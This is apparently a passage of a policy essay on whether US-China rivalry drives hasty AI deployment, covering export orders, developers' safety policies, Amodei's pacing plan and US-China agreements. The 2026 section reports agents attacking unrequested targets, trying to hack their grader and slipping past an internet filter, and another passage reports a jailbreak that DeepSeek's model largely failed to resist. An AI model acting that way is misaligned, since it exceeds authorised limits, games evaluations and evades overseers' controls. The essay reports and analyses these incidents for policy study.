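The law firm Mayer Brown found the order unprecedented. The department had not previously treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also said in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. One of the order's two legal grounds concerned the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia, but the order applied to every foreigner in the world. An Anthropic customer with employees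 in Canada sued.

Fear of cyberattacks explains the order better than rivalry with China does, because the order shut out Canadians, and criminals could have used the flaw even if no state were competing with the United States. The timing makes it possible that the administration was also punishing a company it was already fighting in court, but the quick exemption for trusted partners suggests that officials were at least partly concerned with who could use the models. A commercial motive is possible too, since the warning came from another company, though nothing published shows that this company wanted to hurt a competitor.

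Ten days after Trump signed an order that made federal vetting voluntary, his administration forced two of the country's most capable models offline. Whatever the motive, this suggests that a government in a race does not always push for early deployment.

### Giving AI to others

Leaders can also gain influence by spreading AI. In July 2025, Trump signed an executive order to promote exports of American AI as complete packages of chips, cloud services, models, security measures and applications. One aim is to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. The packages can therefore benefit both the buyer and the United States while weakening China's position.

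A buyer of such a package continues to need new chips, cloud services and access to models, which Washington could withhold in a dispute. The June suspension probably made this risk easier to imagine. An ally that saw the newest American models disappear overnight has a reason to keep an alternative ready, so withholding AI can conflict with spreading it.

Chinese open-weight models are an alternative. According to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), China exports cheap, "good enough" models and whole technology systems to gain data, influence over technical standards and leverage across much of the developing world.

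A downloaded model gives China less leverage than it might seem to, because nobody can take it back. A country that runs Alibaba's Qwen on its own computers can keep using it after a quarrel with Beijing. China would gain more lasting influence if that country also bought Chinese cloud services, relied on Chinese updates and trained its engineers on Chinese systems.

Companies also have ordinary commercial reasons to release their models. The Cipher Brief's article says that Alibaba opened Qwen to win customers for its cloud business and DeepSeek opened its models to attract researchers. Qwen has had more than 700 million downloads, and developers have built over 180,000 other models from it. ByteDance keeps Doubao, which has more than 100 million daily users, closed. This variety would be surprising if Beijing were directing companies to give AI away as foreign policy. Commercial motives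 explain the companies' choices at least as well as a wish for dominance does, while Xi's promotion of open-source AI to other governments looks more like foreign policy. American packages also have a commercial purpose, because the companies that supply them get paid.

### China's release rules

The Chinese government is more cautious at home. Its rules on generative AI require companies to pass a security assessment before a public launch. They also require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that encourages people to overturn the political system.

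A February 2024 technical document from a Chinese standards committee describes how a company should check this. The company prepares at least 2,000 test questions and has people review a sample of the model's answers, at least 90% of which must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer, and answer at least 95% of a sample of permissible ones. Some of the permissible questions are about China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse everything political.

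These checks can delay a release. Baidu unveiled its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, two weeks after the current rules took effect, when regulators cleared several companies' services together. Baidu may have needed some of those five months to improve the product. The process has since become routine, and 302 services had completed it by the end of 2024. According to The Cipher Brief's article, early review streamlines deployment. The checks could well delay a model's release but help it spread faster afterward, because hospitals and government offices know that the authorities have accepted it.

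China's AI rules don't cover internal use or services offered only abroad, so they slow a model's release based on whether it could influence Chinese citizens, not on how capable or hard to control it might be. The Communist Party's wish for control at home explains this pattern better than a wish for dominance abroad or a fear of losing control of AI. Commercial interest doesn't explain it, because delays cost Chinese companies money. National security explains it only in the Party's broad sense, which treats a threat to its rule as a threat to the nation. Some provisions, however, also protect privacy and prevent discrimination.

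American officials have political preferences about AI too. In his memo, Hegseth told the Pentagon not to use models with ideological "tuning", but this applies only to what one department uses. The Chinese rules cover what any company may offer the public.

### Telling the motives apart

A wish for dominance can lead a government to speed up the use of AI, restrict it or spread it, so none of these policies is strong evidence of that wish. Decisions are better evidence when safety, dominance and revenue would each favor a different choice. A government that only wanted to be safe would accept equal limits on autonomous weapons if it could verify them and both armies could still defend themselves, while a government that wanted to dominate would refuse because it would lose its lead. A government that cared only about revenue would let Nvidia sell China its best chips. Washington has not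 done this, but it has let Nvidia sell older ones and taken a share of the money, so it seems to want both the lead and the revenue.

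## Has rivalry between states made developers release AI with less care?

Developers have sometimes hurried to release AI, but most of the evidence suggests that the cause was competition between companies, and the closest competitors are usually in the same country. Rivalry with China has more clearly affected American law and how much developers think they can risk slowing down.

Blaming a careless release on rivalry between states requires evidence that the developer felt pressure to hurry, that it took less care as a result, and that the pressure came from a foreign state. The last is the hardest to show, because a company may hurry because of a nearby competitor, because it needs revenue, or because a Chinese company is taking its customers. Its executives could have any of these reasons without caring which state is more powerful. A useful test is whether the company would have done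 the same if all its competitors had been American.

### Two spacecraft in 1967

The question is hard to answer even when a race between states is official policy. On 27 January 1967, a fire killed three American astronauts in the Apollo 1 capsule during a launch-pad rehearsal. NASA's review board thought an electrical fault had probably started it. Pure oxygen in the cabin, a lot of flammable material and a hatch the crew couldn't open quickly made it deadly. The board also criticised the capsule's design and workmanship.

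President Kennedy had promised a Moon landing by the end of the decade, so members of Congress asked whether the schedule had compromised safety. NASA's leaders denied it. Their denial was plausible, because the agency had used pure oxygen on all its earlier crewed flights without a fire, and its engineers may have accepted the danger out of habit.

Three months later, the cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died when the parachute of Soyuz 1 failed. Soviet managers had launched him even though all three uncrewed test missions had gone wrong, and participants later recalled political pressure to fly. Historians have questioned the most famous version of the story, which depends on one former KGB officer's account. In that version, Yuri Gagarin and his colleagues listed 203 faults in a memo that never reached the leadership.

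Investigators of both accidents found it much easier to establish what had failed than how far the race was to blame. With AI there is usually no wreckage to examine, so the evidence is mostly company documents, staff members' statements to reporters and release dates.

### DeepSeek and the shorter tests

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's best public model on many tests and was far cheaper to use. A week later, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on social media that R1 was impressive and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". This is good evidence that a Chinese developer led an American one to speed up its releases.

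It is harder to show that R1 made OpenAI less careful. OpenAI released its o3-mini model on 31 January, but it had announced the approximate date in December. On 2 February it gave paying customers deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, but it didn't publish the tool's safety report until 25 February, about three weeks later. OpenAI said it had tested the tool before the launch, so this is stronger evidence that it disclosed the risks late than that it skipped tests.

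Altman's reaction also does not show that he was worried about the Chinese state. R1 threatened OpenAI's sales, as an equally good and cheap model from France would have.

The evidence of reduced care is stronger for spring 2025. In April, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside testers to check new models for dangerous capabilities from several months to days. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was tested for about six months, while some people testing the o3 model had less than a week. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were found only after two months.

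The newspaper's sources blamed competition for OpenAI's shorter tests, but the competitors it named, Meta, Google and xAI, are all American. DeepSeek may have added to the pressure, though the report contains no evidence that OpenAI would have kept the longer tests without DeepSeek.

OpenAI has another explanation for testing faster. According to its safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), advances in reasoning now let it improve models with less new training, so it releases them more often. It therefore relies on automated tests, with slower "deep dives" by experts when its safety advisers ask for them. A small upgrade may well need less testing than GPT-4 did. But the automated tests measure only proxies for dangerous capabilities, and they could miss a capability that takes experts two months to find.

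China played almost no part in an earlier rush to release AI products. ChatGPT's success in late 2022 alarmed Google. Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, saw a chance to take some of Google's search business, and in February 2023 it opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited group of users. The chatbot threatened some of them and declared its love to a reporter, and within two weeks Microsoft had limited conversations to five questions each. No Chinese company had yet released a comparable product. Competition among American companies was evidently enough to cause a rush, so the presence of a Chinese competitor two years later does not by itself show that the cause had changed.

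### OpenAI's competitor clause

As The Decoder noted, OpenAI published a new version of its safety policy shortly after the Financial Times report on shorter safety reviews. The policy requires safeguards when a model reaches a "High" level of capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, and stricter ones at a "Critical" level. If another developer releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area.

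Under a clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company may adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a public summary, gives the same conditions. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause had drawn criticism.

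The clause applies to "another frontier AI model developer" and does not mention states, so a careless release by Meta in California would have the same effect as one by DeepSeek in Hangzhou.

The reasoning behind the clause is stronger for misuse than for loss of control. If a criminal group can already get help with a cyberattack from a competitor's unguarded model, a second unguarded model adds little risk. But if two developers each have a system with an independent 10% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is 19%, so the second system nearly doubles the risk. In that case, OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent the company from lowering its safeguards, though OpenAI itself decides whether the condition applies.

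The condition that OpenAI stay more protective than its competitor would keep two companies with the same clause from repeatedly undercutting each other's safeguards, because each would have to remain the more careful one. However, every other developer may still lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer. OpenAI also takes competitors into account in its ordinary decisions, since its safety advisers consider the "baseline risk" from models that others have already released.

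### Anthropic's "significant lead"

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) made its promise to delay depend on competitors. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did, although it left room to revise the policy if competitors were less careful. The new commitments cover "highly capable" models, roughly those that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year.

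| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| No competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor that has or will soon have one can make that argument | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor is close and can't make that argument | No promise to delay |

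The third row follows from the other two, because neither promise covers that case. That is also where a developer would feel the most pressure. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. In July, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still had an appendix on competitors.

One reason Anthropic gives is that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. That reason applies whatever countries the developers are in. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, mentions a second reason. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive, which it would have had even without competitors, not to admit that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because admitting it could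 force the company to adopt very costly measures or stop work.

Anthropic's policy mentions states mainly as attackers who might steal or misuse a model. The first version, from September 2023, also allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that it threatened a global catastrophe, but only after consulting governments. By 2026, a general rule about competitors had replaced this exception.

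Chinese developers would count as competitors under that rule, but they may not change the result. Suppose Anthropic's nearest American competitor is one month behind and its nearest Chinese competitor is six months behind. Anthropic then has no significant lead, and it wouldn't have one even if China had no AI industry. Chinese developers would matter if the other American developers all became careful. Under the second row of the table, Anthropic would then have to match their care, unless a careless Chinese developer was about to build an equally capable model.

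The new commitments can't have caused hasty releases before February 2026, and their threshold is high enough that they may not have affected any release since. They matter mainly because they state what Anthropic expects to do under pressure.

### The argument that rules help China

A developer may also take less care because the law doesn't require more, and politicians have cited competition with China when debating such laws. In September 2026, a group of Democrats asked the Speaker of the House, Republican Mike Johnson, to delay a recess so that Congress could pass AI safeguards. CBS News reported that Johnson replied that rushing regulations into law would make the United States lose the race to China, which he called a threat to every American.

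In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea that a country should give up AI safety rules to get ahead of its rivals. He thinks this idea rests on three assumptions: that a faster country will gain a lasting lead, that safety rules seriously slow innovation, and that the lead will do more for national security than the rules would have.

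Abiri answers the first with evidence that Chinese models caught up quickly. The measured gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, though a small gap in test scores can still take months to close. He answers the second partly with companies' reports that clear rules make their work easier, and partly with research on environmental regulation, including a review that found generally small effects on competitiveness. Car manufacturing isn't a very close comparison for AI, where a few months can matter, but given this finding, the burden of proof is on those who claim that a rule would make a country fall behind.

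How much a rule would shrink the American lead over China depends on what it delays. Suppose a law made every American developer test its models for an extra month before public release. The lead would shrink by a month, but only once, because a developer can train its next model while it tests the last. A lead of four to eight months would become one of three to seven. A law that delayed training would shrink the lead more, since each delay could push back all later models. Johnson's warning was about safeguards in general, but it is much more plausible for rules that delay training than for rules that delay only release.

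The argument has probably helped to stop some rules, though rarely by itself. President Biden had ordered the developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. President Trump revoked that order on his first day in office in January 2025, and a few days later issued his own order on American leadership in AI. But Republicans had already promised the revocation in their platform the previous summer, where they objected that Biden's order imposed left-wing ideas as well as hindering innovation.

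California's SB 1047 is also mixed evidence. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to test them for catastrophic risks. OpenAI opposed it in August 2024, partly by arguing that the federal government should set rules that affect competitiveness and national security. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the next month, but he said he did so because it covered models based on their size and cost instead of how people used them.

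The largest attempt to use competition with China to justify deregulating AI failed. In May 2025, the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, whose supporters warned that without it America would lose the AI arms race to China. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done", but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Several Republicans objected that it would override state laws protecting children and musicians.

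California passed SB 53 that September, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December. Both require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Trump tried again that month with an executive order that described a race with adversaries for supremacy. The order can't repeal state laws, but it directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

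Companies have used the rivalry to argue against regulation, though they have made other arguments too. In its advice on the American AI plan of 2025, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google described a global competition that policy would decide. In an essay against AI safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. These statements don't show how much less careful developers became as a result, because a developer might have done the required tests even without regulation, or found a way to comply without being more careful.

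The federal government has imposed few binding rules on American developers, so state rivalry may have affected safety more than any single defeated bill suggests. A politician who expects opponents to call a rule a gift to China may never propose it, and that effect would leave hardly any record.

### What developers stopped in 2026

Several American developers stopped work in 2026, which suggests that fear of China did not force them to press on regardless of danger. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the system grading them.

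OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to its own account, *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, which had found similar but less severe incidents, stopped its external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

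OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was the first the company rated Critical for cybersecurity. The company's 2025 policy required it to halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August, OpenAI stopped internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. It announced the Critical rating on 1 September and began releasing the model to selected organisations two days later. OpenAI reserved the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

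This release was restricted but fairly quick. OpenAI said that paying ChatGPT users would get Astra within days, so it restricted certain uses of the model more than access to it. A sceptic could say that the company found a way to keep to its schedule, while a defender could answer that the whole purpose of the safeguards was to block the most dangerous uses.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is clearer evidence of restraint. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other work in which its most capable models used tools, including training and testing, the Press Trust of India reported. About a week later, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests,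 the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

American politicians talked about the race with China throughout these months, so the rivalry didn't make a pause impossible. But OpenAI might have stopped earlier or for longer with no rival behind it, and two weeks is only an eighth of a four-month lead. OpenAI also had business reasons to pause, because the incidents were public and embarrassing. By September it faced a Senate investigation, Axios reported, and another attack could have hurt its business more than a late product would. A pause while a Chinese model was level with the best American one would be much stronger evidence that developers will put safety ahead of the race.

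The US government also did not always want AI deployed quickly. In June it suspended Anthropic's newest models. In the same month, Anthropic had reportedly placed about half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to support offensive cyber operations, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. National security concerns seem to have sped up one kind of deployment and halted another at the same company within a few weeks.

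The clearest change since October came in December, when the six signers of the White House accord agreed to hire external auditors. The agreement is more consistent with the summer's caution than with an unrestrained race, but it doesn't show that any developer has delayed a release because of an auditor.

### Can a lead buy time for caution?

In an essay of September 2026, Amodei blames commercial incentives for a race to the bottom and argues that competition with China limits how far American developers can slow down in response. His plan has three steps. Developers would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Altman promised that OpenAI would match it,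 and Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

The second step depends on the American lead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises the argument that democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow by more, those projects could pull ahead. Amodei therefore wants the largest possible lead, to provide what he calls "breathing room".

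Developers who slow down or stop until their rivals catch up gain only as much time as the length of their lead. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and halve their pace, while Chinese developers continue as before. After a year, the Americans have made six months' worth of progress and the Chinese twelve, so the two are level. The Americans have reached that point six months later than they otherwise would have. Stopping completely for six months would have gained them the same amount of time.

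Amodei hopes for an extra year or two to make AI safer. A lead of four to eight months is too short for the second step alone to provide that time. Either the lead has to grow, which is one reason he supports tight export controls, or China has to slow down as well.

However, Chinese progress might slow even without an agreement, because Chinese developers learn from American ones. Suppose that when the Americans halve their pace, the Chinese fall to three-quarters of theirs. The lead would then last two years, and the Americans would gain a full year. Amodei's plan depends heavily on how much of China's progress comes from following American developers, which nobody knows. China could also speed up if it saw a chance to overtake, which would end the lead sooner.

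The more obvious objection is that defending a large lead could provoke China. In formal models, a larger lead lets the front-runner be more careful, unless the laggard also starts to care more about losing. Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, warns that an overwhelming American lead could look to China like "a closing window". He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, Foreign Policy magazine's research arm, which suggested that Beijing might act against Taiwan or disrupt American projects if it believed American companies were close to AGI.

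China hasn't done what this objection warns it might do, but its reaction to Amodei's essay gives the objection some support. Alberto quotes the state newspaper Global Times, which called the proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development" and preserve American hegemony. The plan's third step needs China's cooperation, which is harder to get if China regards the second step as hostile.

In a May 2026 paper about two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in both developing and deploying AI. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, disputes the assumption that the next two years will decide the competition, and points out that Amodei had published a similar pair of scenarios in January 2025. If the decisive period keeps moving later, a developer that believes in it will always have a reason to put off slowing down.

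Bauschard also accuses Amodei, not quite fairly, of contradicting himself by fearing that AI could escape human control while assuming that China's AI would obey China. In the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects will risk losing control of their AI, and that they could dominate democracies militarily if they keep it, which are consistent worries. Bauschard makes a stronger point when he asks what the lead consists of. America might have the best model while China has AI in more factories and vehicles, and it isn't obvious which of these advantages a slower pace would put at risk.

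A lead over China gives American companies time to be careful, but none of them has a reason to use it that way as long as each fears the others. American developers already had a lead of several months before September, and by Amodei's own account they used it to go faster. He writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors.

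Amodei recognises this, which is why his second step is an agreement between companies. He notes that some forms of agreement would be legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts what competitors may agree on. Many people who build these systems seem to share his view that no company can do enough alone. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to prepare to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a Washington think tank.

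Amodei's position is also commercially convenient. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. An agreed limit on the pace could protect its position as it prepares to sell shares to the public and speaks of a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf thinks the real race is for market share and investors' money. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but objects to letting the companies set the rules. Anthropic's interest doesn't make its argument wrong, and letting outside evaluators in could hurt the company if they find problems. But Anthropic talks about China's lead while competing mostly with OpenAI, so outsiders have reason to ask which rival it has in mind.

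### Are Chinese developers less careful?

Amodei argues in part that Chinese projects would run risks that American companies are working hard to prevent. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to superintelligence, tested a similar claim in its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025. A panel of outside experts graded eight developers on areas including risk assessment, safety plans and disclosure.

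| Developer | Country | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ |
| OpenAI | United States | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States and Britain | C |
| xAI | United States | D |
| Z.ai | China | D |
| Meta | United States | D |
| DeepSeek | China | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− |

The Chinese developers all did poorly, but xAI and Meta did about as badly. In both countries, the developers that trailed the frontier tended to get the lowest grades. This fits the idea that laggards take more risks, applied here to companies. It also fits the simpler explanation that the leaders have more money and staff for safety, and eight companies are too few to distinguish between the two explanations.

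The index relies heavily on what companies publish. That puts Chinese developers at a disadvantage, because their regulators' mandatory checks are mostly not public. But those checks mainly cover political content and other harms to users, so passing them is weak evidence that a model wouldn't help with a cyberattack.

Direct tests found a larger difference. In September 2025, the US government's CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards. The American models tested complied with 8%. CAISI isn't a neutral judge, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls against China, but the gap is too large to dismiss on those grounds. The gap also matters more for models like DeepSeek's, which anyone can download, because the developer can't add a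 missing safeguard to copies people already have.

Neither assessment shows that rivalry with America caused the weaker safeguards. DeepSeek is a small company that gained users by giving away a cheap and capable model, and it might have spent little on safeguards even without the rivalry. Some Chinese institutions take the dangers seriously. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told CBS News that the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in Shanghai is highly regarded for its safety work. Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, has written that the danger of human extinction from AI is growing by the day.

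Amodei's claim therefore holds up fairly well as a comparison between Anthropic and DeepSeek, but less well as one between the United States and China. Some American developers got the same grade as the Chinese ones, and the most serious known escape by AI agents in 2026 happened at OpenAI.

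## Can states that compete for power still agree on limits?

In a purely zero-sum contest, any agreement that helps one side hurts the other, so one side always has a reason to refuse or break it. If two rivals accept a limit that requires each to give something up, and both keep it for years, their contest is probably not zero-sum. Talks are much weaker evidence, because a government that cares only about its lead may still negotiate to calm its allies or learn what its rival is doing.

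Accepting a limit that requires a sacrifice can be stronger evidence that a government doesn't see the contest as zero-sum than agreeing to talks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a government holds the zero-sum view. If governments with that view would agree to talks 80% of the time and other governments 90% of the time, seeing the government agree to talks raises the probability that it doesn't hold the view from 50% to only 53%. If the two kinds of government would accept the limit 10% and 60% of the time, respectively, seeing the government accept it raises that probability from 50% to 86%.

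Two governments that care only about their lead might both sign an agreement that burdens them both, because each expects the limit to hurt the other more. At least one of them must be wrong, and it should want to leave once it finds out. An agreement that lasts is therefore better evidence that they care about something besides their lead than one they have just signed.

### The hotline and the test ban of 1963

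During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The Soviet ambassador later recalled giving his coded telegrams to a Western Union messenger on a bicycle. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, which began working on 30 August. It was a pair of teleprinters, not the red telephone people remember, because leaders are less likely to misread a written message than to mishear a spoken one.

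The hotline between Washington and Moscow cost very little and did not limit any weapons. Its first important use was during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when President Johnson told Soviet leaders that American aircraft were flying towards the fighting to help a damaged American ship. Both sides were safer because the Soviet leaders knew this, and neither side lost any power.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed on 5 August 1963, required them to give up more. It banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The United States gave up tests that its generals wanted to use to study how a nuclear attack would affect missile silos and radar. The Soviet Union gave up testing very large bombs, in which it led. In 1961 it had exploded one of about 50 megatons, more than 3,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

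Negotiators had tried for years to ban all tests, but could not agree on how to check for underground ones. A small underground explosion could look like an earthquake on the instruments of the time. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union, which suspected spying, would allow no more than three. The negotiators therefore left underground tests out of the treaty. Each side could detect other kinds of test from outside its rival's territory, using aircraft that collected radioactive dust, instruments that picked up pressure waves, and soon satellites, so the treaty provided for no inspectors.

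The United States and the Soviet Union kept competing after the treaty, but moved their nuclear tests underground. About two-thirds of all their tests took place after it, and the Soviet arsenal grew from a few thousand warheads to about 40,000 in the 1980s. Compliance was also imperfect. In January 1965, radioactive debris from a Soviet underground explosion drifted across the border, which the treaty forbade, and the United States complained but did not withdraw.

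Both countries gained from less radioactive fallout, which had been turning up in milk and children's teeth, and neither had to fall behind the other to get this benefit. This explains the treaty better than competition does. A sceptic could argue that both governments signed for competitive reasons, since Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told the Senate that the treaty would slow Soviet progress and prolong American superiority, because the United States had more experience of testing underground. But this can't explain why Moscow kept the treaty for decades when it could have left with three months' notice.

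Both also hoped to make it harder for other countries to build bombs. China, which was about to test its first, denounced the treaty as a fraud meant to preserve the existing nuclear powers' monopoly. It refused to sign and exploded its bomb in October 1964. The treaty was therefore positive-sum for the two rivals, but they gained partly by disadvantaging China. It shows that states competing hard for power can keep to a limit if each can verify the other's compliance on its own and they can still compete in other ways.

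### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and officials held the first round in May 2024, according to Fudan University. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the Americans afterwards called the talks "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive".

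In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MIRI, an American institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, cites the agreement in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The agreement required nothing new of Washington, which had announced the same policy for its own weapons in 2022. It was a bigger step for Beijing, which had suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control that July in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. But neither side gave the other a way to verify compliance, and probably neither had wanted to let a machine make the decision anyway.

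The AI talks resumed only after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, when the two presidents agreed to a dialogue between their governments, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* expresses hope that the dialogue will end a two-year freeze. It credits the 2024 talks with producing a later agreement, presumably the nuclear statement, so talks that set no limits may still lead to a more definite agreement.

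During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their separate accounts nearly match, and both describe the dialogue as an exchange of views on "risks and benefits". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House as writing that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) still calls it "AI". The next exchange was due "by November 2026" in the American version and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

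The two governments' accounts differ more outside the AI items. The Chinese ministry added that the two armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". That promise is missing from Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which appears to reproduce the American fact sheet. The American version includes Trump's call for nuclear arms control talks with Russia and China, which the Chinese list omits. Governments often publish differing accounts of a summit. Liu (2026) compared the two accounts of the May meeting in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and found that both sides claimed "stability" but meant different things by it.

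Neither government has defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each would tell the other. Stan reports that before the summit the Americans had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. Those alerts might not cover an AI system that escapes its developer's control but does little damage, although such a case could be the most useful warning. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, also set a limit on the talks, writing that they must not "drift toward global governance".

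Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the United States and China to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against "illusions" about the countries' differences. In the same speech, he said the United States wanted to "de-risk, not to decouple", according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Sharing good testing methods would reduce the danger each country faces from the other's accidents, but it would not commit developers to act on test results.

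Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI, which he described in three ways. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes all three:

- Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
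- No "major military operation" should start without a human being involved.

These would have very different effects. The first would forbid a ship's defences from shooting down a missile automatically, which some navies have allowed for decades because a person may react too slowly. The third would let a general order an attack and leave thousands of drones to choose their own targets. Only the third is easily compatible with the Autonomous Warfare Command that the Pentagon had announced seven weeks earlier.

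VOA found that no written statement from the meeting contains the understanding. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That is compatible with Bessent's account but much vaguer. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump told Fox News he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations", as long as they didn't destroy trillions of dollars of value. As of 28 November, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

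| Item | Who has confirmed it | What it would slow |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons (2024) | Both governments | Any plan to automate the decision to use them |
| Dialogue (2026) | Both governments | Nothing |
| Incident channel (2026) | Both governments | Nothing |
| Sharing of testing methods (2026) | Bessent, as something he expects | Nothing, unless developers have to use the methods |
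| Human involvement in military AI (2026) | Bessent, speaking to CNBC | Some autonomous weapons, on a strict reading |

None of these items is legally binding, and none slows the training or release of a model. American developers paused some of their work in the summer of 2026, but they did so on their own. The record therefore barely counts against the zero-sum view under the observer's test from the start of this section.

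Promises of restraint would be weak evidence even if the two countries were in a trust dilemma. In the payoff table from "The Manhattan Trap", a state that intends to race gets 2 if its rival holds back and 1 if the rival races. It therefore wants its rival to hold back, and will promise restraint just as a state that intends to hold back would.

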